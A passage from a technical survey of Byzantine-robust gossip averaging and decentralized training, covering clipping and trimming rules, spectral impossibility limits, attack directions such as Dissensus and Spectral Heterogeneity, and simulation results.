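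Farhadkhani and colleagues describe a mixing step by two numbers: $\alpha$, the factor by which it shrinks disagreement, and $\lambda$, the squared drift as a multiple of the disagreement before the step. They proved that nearest-neighbour averaging has $\alpha\le0.988$ and $\lambda$ proportional to $f/n$ when at most one node in eleven is faulty. In their setting, nodes do not wait for slow messages, which makes the task harder. In the notation used here, one round of any robust summation has $\alpha=1-\gamma(1-\delta)$ and $\lambda=\gamma\delta$, and many rounds bring $\alpha$ close to 0 but increase $\lambda$.

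When every message arrives on a complete network, the one-round factor is $8f/(n-f)$ for nearest-neighbour averaging and $4f/(n-f)$ for the $2b$ rule (Gaucher et al., 2026). The first factor is below 1 when fewer than a ninth of the nodes are Byzantine, and the second when fewer than a fifth are. A server that has collected all the vectors can also benefit by carrying out one such round itself and then applying its usual robust average to the results.

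Trimming and clipping can also be combined. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* describes Remove-Then-Clip, a 2024 method by Yang and Ghaderi that discards the farthest neighbours and clips the others. The method's guarantees, like those for clipping alone, depend on how well connected the honest nodes remain.

### How loose the bound is

For the five fully linked nodes, $\delta=2\cdot2\cdot1/5=0.8$ and $\gamma=1$, so the many-round theorem allows a squared drift of up to

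$$\frac{4\times0.8}{0.2^2}=80$$

times the starting disagreement. The upward push produced a squared drift of 0.507 from a disagreement of 2, a factor of 0.25. The bound is more than 300 times too large for this run. Some of the gap is natural, since the run is one attack on one set of values and the theorem covers all of them. Most of it comes from the proof, and two changes show how much.

The first concerns $\rho$. With links of weight 1, the message that sets the threshold under the $2b$ rule adds no error, so at most $2b-1$ honest messages do, and $\rho=2-1/b$. For $b=1$, $\rho$ is 1, the best possible value, which halves the corruption ratio to 0.4 and lowers the bound from 80 to 4.4.

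The other change is to the way the rounds are chained. The sum above lets attackers have the largest possible drift and the largest possible remaining disagreement in every round, and the one-round theorem forbids this. If $d$ is the distance the mean moves in a round and $V'$ the disagreement afterwards, then $V'+d^2\le\alpha V$, so moving the mean a long way leaves less disagreement to exploit later. Suppose all later rounds together can move the mean by at most $k\sqrt{V'}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

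$$d+k\sqrt{V'}\le\sqrt{1+k^2}\,\sqrt{d^2+V'}\le\sqrt{(1+k^2)\,\alpha}\,\sqrt V ,$$

and the right side equals $k\sqrt V$ when $k^2=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The squared drift therefore never exceeds

$$\frac{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}{\gamma(1-\delta)}\,V^0 .$$

Gaucher and colleagues state the joint limit in their proof but use it only to bound the disagreement. For the five nodes with $\rho=1$, it limits the drift to $0.4/0.6\approx0.67$ of the starting disagreement. The true worst case on this network is therefore between 0.25 and 0.67, and averaging until the nodes agree cannot leave them worse off than not communicating. On larger complete networks, even with $\rho=2$, eight honest nodes for each Byzantine neighbour are enough to guarantee this, instead of 24. On sparse networks, where $\gamma$ is small, the new bound is lower than the geometric series bound only if $\delta$ is above about 0.2.

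A worst-case bound holds for every starting value and every attack on every network with the same $b$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_{\max}$. It is therefore the right tool for deciding whether a network is safe to use, but it predicts the error in a particular run poorly. Ranking two rules by their bounds is also doubtful, because a better proof can change the order without any change in the algorithms.

### What a designer can set

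A smaller step size $\eta$ lowers the one-round bound on squared drift, which is proportional to $\eta$, but most of this advantage disappears over many rounds. Before its last simplification, the proof bounds the mean's movement in a round by $\eta\sqrt{2\rho b\,\mu_{\max}V}$. Halving $\eta$ halves this bound, but the nodes then need about twice as many rounds to agree, so the bound on the total drift is the same for every permitted step size. In the five-node example under the upward push, cutting $\eta$ from $1/5$ to $1/10$ lowers the final drift only from 0.71 to about 0.65.

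A smaller step lets the nodes reach a lower total error if they stop at the right round. With $\eta=1/5$ the lowest total error is 0.432, after the first round. With $\eta=1/10$ it is 0.354, after the third. The smaller step therefore takes three exchanges of messages instead of one, which may matter more than the lower error if the messages are large models.

The number of rounds has a stronger effect when the network is poorly connected. With $\gamma=\delta=0.1$ and the largest permitted step, adding the bound on disagreement to the bound on squared drift gives a guaranteed total error of 0.92 times the starting value after one round and about 0.83 after four. This bound then rises, passes 1 at the tenth round, and approaches 4.7. A designer who needs accuracy more than agreement should stop after about four rounds. One who needs the nodes to hold nearly the same value, whatever it is,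 has to run more rounds and accept a higher bound on the total error. Choosing when to stop requires estimates of $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and both depend on which nodes are honest.

Connectivity is the most valuable of these settings, and often the hardest to change. The bound on the squared drift can be written as

$$\frac{8\rho b\,\mu_{\max}}{(\mu_2-2\rho b)^2}\,V^0 ,$$

so when $b$ is small it falls with the square of $\mu_2$. A new link between honest nodes can only help $\mu_2$. A new link to a stranger may raise $b$ instead. If a fixed share of all nodes is Byzantine, linking everyone to everyone does not make $\delta$ vanish as the network grows: with one node in ten Byzantine, the $2b$ rule has $\delta\approx0.44$ at any size.

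Random contacts offer another way to get good mixing without a dense fixed network. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* proposes a method in which each node requests values from $s$ randomly chosen peers in every round. Attackers cannot choose whom they reach, and with high probability no honest node ever draws too many of them. The required $s$ grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes. With a tenth of the nodes Byzantine, 1,000 rounds and a 99 per cent guarantee, the formula gives 594 peers for a network of 1,000 nodes and 732 for one of 100,000, so the saving appears only in large networks. Because the requests are one-sided, the honest mean drifts slightly even when no node sends false values.

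Link weights determine whether the nodes can set $\eta$ without knowing the whole network. With weights of 1, choosing a safe step requires a bound on $\mu_{\max}$. With the Metropolis–Hastings weights described earlier, no Laplacian eigenvalue exceeds 2, so Gaucher and colleagues recommend $\eta=1/2$. Each node can compute these weights from what its neighbours report.

A Byzantine neighbour can stall a node by sending nothing, so each node must decide how long to wait for messages. Gaucher and colleagues let a node update once the total weight of the missing messages is at most $b$, and prove that this at most doubles $\rho$. Balancing the two errors in their proof, the rule's own error and the error from losing late honest messages, improves the bound from $2\rho$ to $\rho+1$. For the $2b$ rule, $\rho$ then rises from 2 to 3, and the one-round guarantee requires $\mu_2>6b$ instead of $\mu_2>4b$.

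## How many dishonest neighbours averaging can survive

The one-round guarantee for the $2b$ rule needs $\mu_2>4b$. A better rule or a sharper proof may still give a guarantee on a less well-connected network. But if connectivity is too low, the honest nodes cannot tell which messages are false, and no algorithm can guarantee that a round will remove more disagreement than it adds in squared drift.

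### Two worlds that look alike

He and colleagues prove this with an example in which a Byzantine node never sends a suspicious message. Group A consists of $n$ honest nodes, all linked to one another and all holding 0. The group has links to two outside nodes. One appears to belong to a group of $n$ nodes that all hold 0, and the other to a group of $n$ nodes that all hold 1. Only one of these groups exists. A single Byzantine node simulates the other by running the honest algorithm for $n$ imaginary members.

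In the first world, the group of 0s is honest, so the honest average is 0. In the second, the group of 1s is honest, so the honest average is 0.5. Group A receives the same messages in both worlds, however many rounds it waits, so its nodes end with the same values in both. A node that ends at $a$ is $|a|$ away from the honest average in the first world and $|a-0.5|$ away in the second, and at least one of these distances is 0.25 or more.

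The Byzantine node needs only two links, one to A and one to the real group. With $n=100$, that is 2 of 9,903 links and one dishonest node among 201. Classical results on Byzantine agreement put the danger at a third of the nodes, but here one dishonest node is enough because it sits where the network has few links.

The example does not rule out a weaker condition than $c\sqrt b<\gamma$, though He et al. take it to show that this condition cannot be improved. Their theorem guarantees progress when the condition holds. With Metropolis–Hastings weights and $n=100$, the dishonest node's link has a weight of about 0.01 and the spectral gap $\gamma$ is about 0.0002, so the attack works at a Byzantine weight about fifty times $\gamma$. A milder condition, with $b$ in place of $\sqrt b$, would also exclude this network.

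### The spectral limit

In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues showed that if $\mu_{\min}\le 2b$, then for every algorithm there is a network with connectivity $\mu_2\ge\mu_{\min}$ and Byzantine weight at most $b$ on which the algorithm is not $r$-robust for any $r<1$.

The construction has three groups of $m$ nodes. Each node is linked with weight 1 to every other node in its group and to $k$ nodes in each of the other two groups, arranged in a circular pattern. One whole group is Byzantine, and the honest nodes do not know which. Every honest node therefore has exactly $k$ Byzantine neighbours, and $b=k$.

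Suppose first that group 1 holds $x$, group 2 reports $x$ and group 3 reports $y$. If group 3 is dishonest, the honest nodes already agree, and an $r$-robust algorithm must leave them at $x$. Group 1 would receive the same messages if group 2 were dishonest instead, so it must stay at $x$ then too.

Now suppose groups 1 and 2 are honest, with values $x$ and $y$, and group 3 is dishonest, sending $x$ to group 1 and $y$ to group 2. Each honest group receives its own value from one neighbouring group and a different value from the other, so by the first step neither can change its value. The total error does not change, which contradicts $r<1$.

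The vector that is $+1$ on one honest group and $-1$ on the other is an eigenvector of the Laplacian with eigenvalue $2k$, because each node differs by 2 from its $k$ neighbours in the other group and by 0 from the rest. Every other non-zero eigenvalue has the form $m+k\pm|s|$, where $s$ is a sum of $k$ powers of an $m$-th root of unity. All $m$ powers add up to zero, so $|s|$ equals the absolute value of the sum of the other $m-k$ powers, which is at most $m-k$. These eigenvalues are therefore at least $m+k-(m-k)=2k$, so $\mu_2=2k=2b$.

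The smallest case, $m=k=1$, is a triangle in which two honest nodes hold 0 and 1 and the Byzantine node sends each one's value back to it. With $m=100$ and $k=1$, every honest node has 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour. Still no algorithm can help, because only one of those 100 links leads to the other honest group, and more links inside a group do not make up for too few between groups.

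On a complete network with links of weight 1, $\mu_2$ is the number of honest nodes and $b$ is the number of Byzantine ones. The requirement $\mu_2>2b$ then means that fewer than a third of all nodes can be Byzantine, which is the classical limit.

### What each rule tolerates

A rule with robustness constant $\rho$ has a one-round guarantee when $\mu_2>2\rho b$. The table compares the resulting conditions with He and colleagues' own condition for ClippedGossip and one from a 2023 paper by Wu, Chen and Ling. Gaucher and colleagues restate both older conditions in the same terms. The last two columns give the largest number of Byzantine neighbours per honest node that each condition allows on two networks of 100 honest nodes. In the first, all honest nodes are linked to one another. In the second, they form two fully linked groups of 50, and each node is linked to 10 nodes in the other group,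 so $\mu_2=20$ and $\gamma\approx0.29$.

| Rule | Condition | All linked | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | $\mu_2>2b$ | 49 | 9 |
| Clip honest messages of weight $b$ (oracle) | $\mu_2>2b$ | 49 | 9 |
| Clip messages of total weight $2b$ | $\mu_2>4b$ | 24 | 4 |
| Trim messages of total weight $b$ | $\mu_2>8b$ | 12 | 2 |
| ClippedGossip (oracle), He and colleagues' analysis | $\gamma\mu_2\ge cb$ | $100/c$ | $5.8/c$ |
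| Wu, Chen and Ling | $\mu_2\ge 8b\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal H\rvert}$ | 1 | 0 |

In He and colleagues' condition, $c$ is a large constant, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks as the network becomes larger or sparser. The guarantee from Wu, Chen and Ling's condition weakens as the network grows, even when every node is linked to every other. With 10,000 fully linked honest nodes, their condition allows 12 Byzantine nodes, while the $2b$ rule allows 2,499.

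Each row gives a condition under which a proof exists. A rule may still work when the condition in its row fails, but no guarantee based on $\mu_2$ and $b$ alone can go beyond the condition in the first row.

### The gap between $2b$ and $4b$

In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues left open whether a rule can reach $\rho=1$ without knowing who is honest. Later work has not closed the gap, and in February 2026 the same three researchers still listed the $2b$ rule with its old constant. They also found a similar gap in the easier setting where a server collects every vector. With $f$ Byzantine nodes among $n$, no server rule can guarantee an error below the honest disagreement unless $n>3f$. The best rule they know of, a Huber estimator that repeatedly clips the vectors around its current estimate of the mean, needs $n>5f$. Le Caillec and colleagues also study how much corruption gossip can survive,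 but their corrupted nodes follow the averaging protocol, so their results apply to a weaker opponent.

Two refinements from earlier sections narrow the gap. With links of weight 1, the $2b$ rule has $\rho=2-1/b$, so its condition is $\mu_2>4b-2$. For $b=1$ this condition matches the limit, so three fully linked honest nodes can tolerate one dishonest one, but two cannot. For larger $b$, clipping messages of weight $1.62b$ instead of $2b$ lowers the requirement to about $\mu_2>3.24b$.

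A node that can afford more computation can close the gap completely. The argument does not come from these papers, but it is short. Take single numbers first. With $\rho=1$, the robustness inequality requires the output to lie within a distance $r_S$ of $c_S$, the weighted sum of the differences in $S$, for every set $S$ of neighbours that leaves out a weight of at most $b$. Here

$$r_S=\sqrt{b\sum_{j\in S}w_jz_j^2}\,.$$

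Each set therefore gives an interval, and the node needs a point that lies in all of them.

Any two of these intervals overlap. The sums $c_S$ and $c_T$ differ only by the messages in exactly one of the two sets. Those in $S$ but not in $T$ have total weight at most $b$, because $T$ leaves them out, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality they contribute at most $r_S$. Similarly, those in $T$ but not in $S$ contribute at most $r_T$, so $|c_S-c_T|\le r_S+r_T$. Intervals on a line that overlap in pairs all share a point, and the node can use that point as its sum.

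For vectors, the intervals become balls, and pairwise overlap no longer guarantees a common point. On the line, the common point implies that, for any probabilities placed on the sets $S$, the variance of $c_S$ is at most the average of $r_S^2$. Both sides are sums of squares, so adding the inequality over the coordinates proves it for vectors. The minimax theorem then gives a point that lies in every ball.

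With this rule, a round is guaranteed to help whenever $\mu_2>2b$, so the spectral limit is exact. Not knowing who is honest does not by itself cause the loss of a factor of two. But a node must check 176 sets when it has 10 neighbours and $b=3$, and about 53 million when it has 30 neighbours and $b=10$. It is still unknown whether a rule that needs as little computation as sorting and clipping can also reach $\rho=1$ for every $b$.

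### Networks beyond the limit

Gaucher and colleagues prove that any given algorithm fails on some network with $\mu_2\le2b$. They stress that this does not make averaging impossible on every such network. A guarantee that uses other features of the network may cover some of them.

Consider 100 groups of 10 honest nodes arranged in a row. Each node is linked to every other node in its own group and the adjacent groups, and to at most one Byzantine node. The row is so long that $\mu_2$ is only about 0.01, far below $2b=2$. Yet the graph has no bottleneck for a Byzantine node to exploit, since every group has ten nodes, each linked to all ten nodes in the next group.

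An older measure, *$r$-robustness*, does capture this strength. LeBlanc and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses it to design networks of language-model agents. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty sets of nodes, at least one set contains a node with $r$ or more neighbours outside that set. If every node ignores up to $k$ of its incoming links, the network remains at least $(r-k)$-robust. The row of groups is 10-robust however long it is, so each node can discard two suspicious messages per round and the remaining messages will still carry information from one end to the other.

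He and colleagues object that such counts cannot easily account for link weights and do not measure how close the nodes are after a given number of rounds. The counts also concern only whether the nodes agree, not whether they agree on the average.

In the row of groups, the nodes could get near the average by relaying one another's starting values and accepting a relayed value only when two neighbours report the same one. A single lying neighbour cannot supply both reports, so every honest value reaches everyone intact. If there are 30 liars in all, each node then holds 1,000 true values and at most 30 false ones, as if the network were complete, and the $2b$ rule works with a wide margin. But each node now has to forward about a thousand values instead of one, and the nodes need a list of who is in the network. He et al. regard globally known identities as an impossible assumption on general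 networks.

### Staying inside the honest values

The work on approximate consensus from 2012 to 2014 kept the nodes inside the convex hull of the honest values but, as Gaucher and colleagues point out, its goal was not to reach their average. For single numbers, the hull is the range from the lowest honest value to the highest. In the worked example, where this range is −2 to 2, the nodes could all meet at 2 and satisfy the requirement, although the total error would double from 2 to 4.

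The requirement is harder to meet for vectors, for much the same reason as in the three-group argument. Put three honest nodes at the corners $P$, $Q$ and $R$ of a triangle in the plane, and let a fourth, Byzantine node send each of them that node's own position. The node at $P$ must choose a point that is safe whichever of the other nodes is Byzantine. The honest values span only the side from $P$ to $R$ if the node at $Q$ is Byzantine, and only the side from $P$ to $Q$ if the node at $R$ is. These sides meet only at $P$, so the node cannot move, and by the same argument neither can the other two.

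Each extra coordinate allows one more corner, and so one more honest node that a single dishonest node can keep from changing its value. This is why the minimum of $(d+2)f+1$ nodes, which Vaidya proved in 2014, grows with the dimension $d$.

The $2b$ rule works on the triangle. Let its sides have length 1, let all links have weight 1, and set $\eta=1/3$. If the liar repeats each node's own position, no honest message is shortened, and all three nodes reach the exact average in one round. If the liar instead pushes all three in the same direction, they meet one third of a unit from the average. The total error still falls from 0.33 to 0.11, but each side is only 0.29 from the average, so a push straight toward a side moves the nodes outside the triangle. That is harmless if only closeness to the average matters. If a value outside the honest range could do damage, as with a control signal,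 the extra nodes may be worth adding.

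## Attacks on the average and what simulations measured

While a guarantee for averaging covers every message a Byzantine node could send, a simulation covers only the attacks programmed into it, so a rule can look strong because the attack was weak. In most designs the attacker sends honest node $i$ the value $x_i+\zeta_i a_i$, where the vector $a_i$ is the direction of the push and $\zeta_i\ge0$ is its scale. The direction determines whether the push adds to the drift or to the disagreement. The attacker's best scale depends on the rule.

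### Pushing the nodes together or apart

The *Consensus* attack pushes every node in the same direction in every round, like the steady upward push in the worked example. Pushes in the same direction do not cancel in the mean, so for given thresholds no other attack moves it further in one round. Because the direction stays fixed, these movements add up over successive rounds. With a constant threshold of 2, the five fully linked nodes drift by 0.4 per round, or 12 after thirty rounds. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, conclude that nodes with a constant threshold have to limit the number of rounds. Thresholds that shrink with the disagreement limit the total drift, since this attack does not keep the nodes apart.

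*Dissensus*, which He and colleagues introduced, tries to prevent that agreement. With mixing weights $W_{ij}$, each Byzantine neighbour of node $i$ sends

$$x_i-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\sum_{k\in\mathcal H}W_{ik}(x_k-x_i)}{\sum_{j\ \text{Byzantine}}W_{ij}} .$$

If $\varepsilon_i=1$ and node $i$ clips nothing, the false messages cancel the honest ones and the node stays where it is. A larger $\varepsilon_i$ drives it away from its honest neighbours.

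Gaucher and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper why this direction is a natural choice. Take the sum of $w_{ij}\|x_i-x_j\|^2$ over honest links as the measure of disagreement. For a small step size, the errors $e_i$ that the attackers cause in one round change this sum by about

$$2\eta\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\big\langle (LX)_i,\,e_i\big\rangle,\qquad (LX)_i=\sum_{k\in\mathcal H}w_{ik}(x_i-x_k).$$

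Each term depends on only one node and is largest when $e_i$ points along $(LX)_i$, the Dissensus direction. The attack is therefore the worst case for one small step, under a measure that includes only differences between linked nodes.

Honest gossip repairs some of that damage almost at once. The damage that lasts longest lies along the eigenvector for $\mu_2$, which gossip shrinks most slowly. Graph theorists call it the *Fiedler vector*. Its entries put the nodes in order from one end of the network to the other, and their signs split the network into two halves with few links between them. Repeating the calculation for the disagreement many rounds ahead leaves only this eigenvector. If $v$ is the Fiedler vector scaled to length 1, the *Spectral Heterogeneity* attack of Gaucher and colleagues uses

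$$a_i=v_i\sum_{k\in\mathcal H}v_k\,x_k ,$$

which pushes the two halves apart along the line that already separates them.

A small example shows the difference. Four honest nodes are connected in a line and hold the values 0, 4, 2 and 6. The attackers can shift each node's value by one unit, and the nodes then run one round of honest gossip with $\eta=1/\mu_{\max}\approx0.29$.

| Attack | Values after the push | Sum of squared differences across links | Disagreement one honest round later |
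|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 4, 2, 6 | 36 | 1.96 |
| Dissensus | −1, 5, 1, 7 | 88 | 2.95 |
| Spectral Heterogeneity | −1, 3, 3, 7 | 32 | 4.69 |

Dissensus more than doubles the differences across links, while Spectral Heterogeneity slightly lowers them. One round later, the differences are larger under Spectral Heterogeneity. It puts 85 per cent of its squared push along the Fiedler vector, compared with only about 15 per cent for Dissensus, and gossip removes the rest of the Dissensus push in a single round.

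Each of the three directions is optimal for a simpler quantity, not for the total error over many rounds, which is what matters for the honest nodes. The two disagreement attacks are also approximate because they drop terms in $\eta^2$, and Spectral Heterogeneity assumes that later rounds are free of interference.

### Choosing the scale

In the 2024 version of their work, Gaucher and colleagues chose the scale of the attack according to the type of aggregation rule. Against clipping, they made the scale arbitrarily large, since the receiver shortens the message anyway. Against trimming, they placed the message just inside the distance at which the receiver would discard it. They also ran a baseline called *No Attack*, in which each Byzantine node repeats the receiver's own value.

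In the 2025 simulations, the attackers try a range of scales for each honest node separately and keep the one that takes the rule's output furthest from the true sum of honest differences. Gaucher and colleagues also centre each false message on the receiver's own value. They built on earlier code from Farhadkhani and colleagues, which centred the messages on the average of all honest nodes. In a sparse network, that average may be far from any value the receiver's honest neighbours hold.

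The simulations also include two attacks designed for training with a server. *A Little Is Enough* (ALIE; Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) pushes along the vector of standard deviations of the honest values in each coordinate. *Fall of Empires* (FOE; Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2020) pushes against the honest mean. Both give every node the same direction, so in an averaging task they are variants of the Consensus attack. FOE works poorly when the honest average is close to zero, as it is in all the averaging runs below, because the push reverses once the mean crosses zero. It makes more sense in training, where the vector to reverse is a gradient.

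### The first measurements

In the earliest of these simulations, He and colleagues varied the spectral gap $\gamma$, which measures the network's connectivity, and the largest Byzantine weight $b$ around an honest node, then recorded the squared error after the last round. Under ClippedGossip, the error rose almost linearly with $b/\gamma^2$, and neither $b$ nor $1/\gamma^2$ alone accounted for it. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which average values instead of differences, had a large error even with few attackers on a well-connected network.

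Later theory supports the ratio. When the mixing weights sum to 1, $\mu_2$ is at least the spectral gap as He and colleagues define it, so for small $b$ the many-round bound on the squared drift is at most about $16\rho\, b/\gamma^2$ times the starting disagreement. The constant is much too large for the bound to predict the error, but the bound depends on $b$ and $\gamma$ in the way the simulations found.

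### Networks in which every node is linked to every other

In 2024, Gaucher and colleagues compared five rules on 20 fully connected nodes, increasing the number of Byzantine nodes among them. The rules were the Global Clipping Rule, its simplified version, the $2b$ rule, trimming, and the rule of thumb that clips $b+1$ messages. Honest nodes started from independent five-dimensional Gaussian vectors. After 30 rounds, they divided the total error by its starting value and averaged the result over 200 random draws. A value above 1 means the nodes would have done better not to communicate.

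Under the worst attack on each rule, the Global Clipping Rule and the $2b$ rule had lower error than trimming and the rule of thumb. The rule of thumb did better than the $2b$ rule when the Byzantine nodes repeated the receiver's value, which the authors interpreted as a sign that the rule of thumb clips too little. The Global Clipping Rule had about the same error under every attack and therefore did worse than the others under No Attack and Dissensus. Its cap depends on the drift that attackers could have caused, so it stops the averaging at about the same point whether or not they caused any.

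The Consensus and Spectral Heterogeneity attacks did far more harm than Dissensus. Consensus did more harm because a complete network removes disagreement within a round or two but can never remove drift. The success of Spectral Heterogeneity is harder to explain. On a complete network, all non-zero eigenvalues are equal and every vector whose entries add up to zero is a Fiedler vector, so there is no theoretical reason to prefer one. The result may depend on which one the software returns. When the scale is very large and the receiver clips, only the sign of each entry matters. A vector with one positive entry and many small negative ones then pushes nearly all the nodes the same way, which is close to a Consensus attack.

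In the run with 16 honest and two Byzantine nodes, all linked, where the shared threshold had the lowest error under the Consensus attack, the local rules brought the honest nodes into agreement but let their mean drift. The size of this drift can be estimated from the set-up. The expected starting disagreement is about 4.7, and a node's second-farthest honest neighbour is typically about 4 away. The $2b$ rule sets the threshold at that distance when both attackers are farther out. With $\eta=1/16$, the mean then moves by about $2\times4/16=0.5$ in the first round and very little afterwards. The squared drift is roughly a twentieth of the starting error, while the bound from the many-round theorem is 8 times the starting error.

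Gaucher and colleagues say that the conclusion would be the same for the other attacks. That is hard to reconcile with their larger comparison, where the shared threshold lost its advantage under Dissensus and No Attack.

The authors say that 30 rounds are enough for convergence without attackers. For 16 fully linked honest nodes with two Byzantine neighbours each, the general form of the theorem behind the shared threshold limits the step size to about $1/1456$. At that step, a round without attackers closes about 1 per cent of the remaining distance to the mean, and about half the starting squared error would remain after 30 rounds. The shared threshold's good results therefore seem to come from a larger step than its guarantee covers.

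Tests with Gaussian starting values favor the local rules. These values are symmetric around their mean, so the drift that unequal clipping causes with skewed values largely cancels.

### A torus with a hub

Gaucher and colleagues tested a torus with one extra honest node linked to all the others, a graph on which the shared threshold permits no communication. They found that only the Spectral Heterogeneity attack disrupted the rule of thumb there.

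With two Byzantine neighbours for each honest node, this network is beyond the spectral limit. Fifteen nodes with four grid links each must form a three-by-five torus, whose algebraic connectivity is about 1.38. The hub adds 1, so $\mu_2\approx2.4$, which is below $2b=4$. Most attacks still failed, which is possible because the limit describes the worst network with a given $\mu_2$. Spectral Heterogeneity is the attack one would expect to succeed here. The Fiedler vector is zero at the hub and changes sign around the five-node loop of the torus, so the attack pulls opposite sides of the loop apart, and the hub is the main shortcut between them.

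### Two groups of thirteen

Gaucher and colleagues (2025) tested the spectral limit directly on 26 honest nodes, split into two fully connected groups of 13, with each node also linked to eight nodes in the other group. This is the honest part of the network in their impossibility proof, with $\mu_2=16$, so no algorithm can have a guarantee when $b \ge 8$. One group started around $+5$ and the other around $-5$ in the first of five coordinates, with Gaussian noise of total variance 1 around each centre. About 96 per cent of the starting error therefore lay along the Fiedler vector.

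In *A Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) ran 100 rounds with six random seeds for each combination of rule, attack and $b$. The plots on their conference poster extend to about $b=15$. They tested the $2b$ rule, trimming, Iterative Outlier Scissors (Wu, Chen and Ling), and a version of ClippedGossip that replaces the honest neighbours in the oracle formula with an equal number of nearest neighbours. Spectral Heterogeneity also did the most harm to the older rules in their training experiments. From the simulations and the training experiments, they conclude that the theory ranks the rules' breaking points correctly and that trimming fails before the limit.

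Without the noise, one can work out by hand where the $2b$ rule and trimming should fail. If one group holds exactly −5 and the other 5, each node has 12 honest neighbours at distance 0 and eight at distance 10, and those eight pull it towards the other group with a total force of 80. The table gives the largest $b$ at which the two groups still move towards each other.

| What the Byzantine neighbours send | Clip $2b$ | Trim $b$ |
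|---|---|---|
| A value far away, on the side opposite the other group | 7 | no limit |
| A value on that side, just nearer than the other group | 7 | 3 |
| The node's own value | 4 | 7 |

The top row shows the badly designed attack that Gaucher and colleagues warn about. Trimming discards every false message, and the network behaves as though it had no attackers. In the middle row, trimming discards $b$ of the eight honest messages from the other group and keeps $b$ false ones of the same length, so the net force is $10(8-2b)$, which is zero at $b=4$. From $b=5$ the groups move apart, and they speed up as the gap widens.

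The bottom row, the No Attack baseline, is the most damaging of the three for the $2b$ rule. Once $2b$ exceeds 8, there are more clipped places than the eight messages from the other group can fill, so the threshold falls to the distance between members of the same group. That distance is zero, so neither group moves. With noise in the starting values, each group would still move a little until its members agreed. The $2b$ rule works up to $b=4$, which is also the largest $b$ its guarantee covers with the sharper constant $\rho=2-1/b$.

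An experimenter who only pushed the groups apart would therefore conclude that the $2b$ rule reaches the spectral limit and is far ahead of trimming. In the worst row for each rule, the gap shrinks to four Byzantine neighbours against three. The search over scales in the 2025 runs should find the attack in the bottom row if it tries scales close to zero. At $b=5$, a distant outward push changes a node's sum by 50, while repeating the node's own value removes the entire honest pull of 80.

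Spectral Heterogeneity is also not the most harmful attack at every $b$. Its pushes are symmetric, so if the groups still converge, they converge to the true average and the attack leaves almost no error. A Consensus attack towards the positive group shifts the point of convergence in that direction. Under the $2b$ rule, this attack leaves $(b/8)^2$ of the starting error in the noiseless set-up, which is a quarter at $b=4$ and all of it at $b=8$, where the nodes converge to 5. For trimming, with the false messages just inside the cut, the fraction is $b^2/(8-b)^2$, which reaches 1 at $b=4$. ALIE comes close to this attack in the simulated network, because the standard deviation there is about 5 in the first coordinate and below 0.5 in the others.

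### Random networks

The remaining averaging experiment varies connectivity while every honest node has four Byzantine neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues drew random networks of 20 honest nodes in which each possible link existed with probability $p$, using 12 values of $p$ between 0.25 and 1 and six seeds. The nodes again started from Gaussian vectors with five coordinates and averaged for 100 rounds. Gaucher and colleagues then plotted the remaining error against $\mu_2$.

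With $b=4$ the spectral limit is $\mu_2=8$. The standard guarantee starts at 16 for the $2b$ rule and at 32 for trimming, but 20 honest nodes cannot exceed $\mu_2=20$ even when all of them are linked. No network in the experiment therefore satisfies the condition for trimming, and only the densest satisfy the one for clipping, so most of the range tests the rules without a guarantee. At $p=0.25$ an honest node has about five honest neighbours and four Byzantine ones. The curves are smoothed with a four-point moving average, which makes the trend easier to see but blurs the value of $\mu_2$ at which a rule breaks down.

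The networks in the 2024 and 2025 averaging runs have at most 26 honest nodes, which is small for the theory's most important comparison. With 26 nodes, Wu, Chen and Ling's condition is only about five times as strict as the one for trimming, and the factor $\gamma$ that weakens the condition for ClippedGossip is still 0.64 for the two groups of 13. Simulations on large, sparse networks would show whether the older rules fail once their proofs no longer apply.

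## Averaging inside model training

Nodes that average once start with some disagreement, remove most of it and stop. When nodes train a model together, however, each one also updates its copy of the model on its own data. Because the data differ, each update moves the copies apart again, which gives attackers new disagreement to exploit at every step.

### A gradient step, then a round of gossip

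The honest nodes want one model $x$ that minimises the average of their losses, $f(x)=\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}f_i(x)$, where $f_i$ measures how badly the model fits node $i$'s data. In *decentralized stochastic gradient descent*, each step has a learning half and an averaging half. Node $i$ draws a small random batch of its data, computes the gradient $g_i^t$ of the loss on that batch, and updates

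$$m_i^t=\beta\, m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^t,\qquad x_i^{t+1/2}=x_i^t-h\,m_i^t ,$$

where $h$ is the learning rate. It then sends $x_i^{t+1/2}$ to its neighbours and runs one round of robust gossip on the models it receives, which gives $x_i^{t+1}$.

The vector $m_i$, called the *momentum*, is a running average of recent gradients. It reduces the noise in gradients computed from small batches. That noise alone makes the honest models differ, which makes malicious models harder to distinguish from honest ones. If the true gradient changes slowly, $\beta=0.9$ cuts the variance of the noise to 1/19 of its original value, and $\beta=0.99$ to about 1/200.

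Momentum cannot remove differences that come from the data. A node that holds mostly pictures of the digit 3 has a gradient that keeps pointing away from everyone else's, however many batches it averages. The usual measure of this *heterogeneity* is a number $\zeta^2$ such that, for every model $x$,

$$\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\zeta^2 .$$

Suppose the five fully linked nodes train a model together. Node $i$ has the loss $(x-x_i)^2$, where the $x_i$ are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the best common model is 0 and $\zeta^2=8$. Every node starts at 0. With $h=0.05$ and exact gradients, a gradient step moves each node a tenth of the way towards its own $x_i$, to −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Each node then runs one round of the $2b$ rule with $\eta=1/5$ while its Byzantine neighbour pushes it upward. The round nearly restores agreement but raises the mean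 to 0.064, and the next gradient step spreads the nodes out again.

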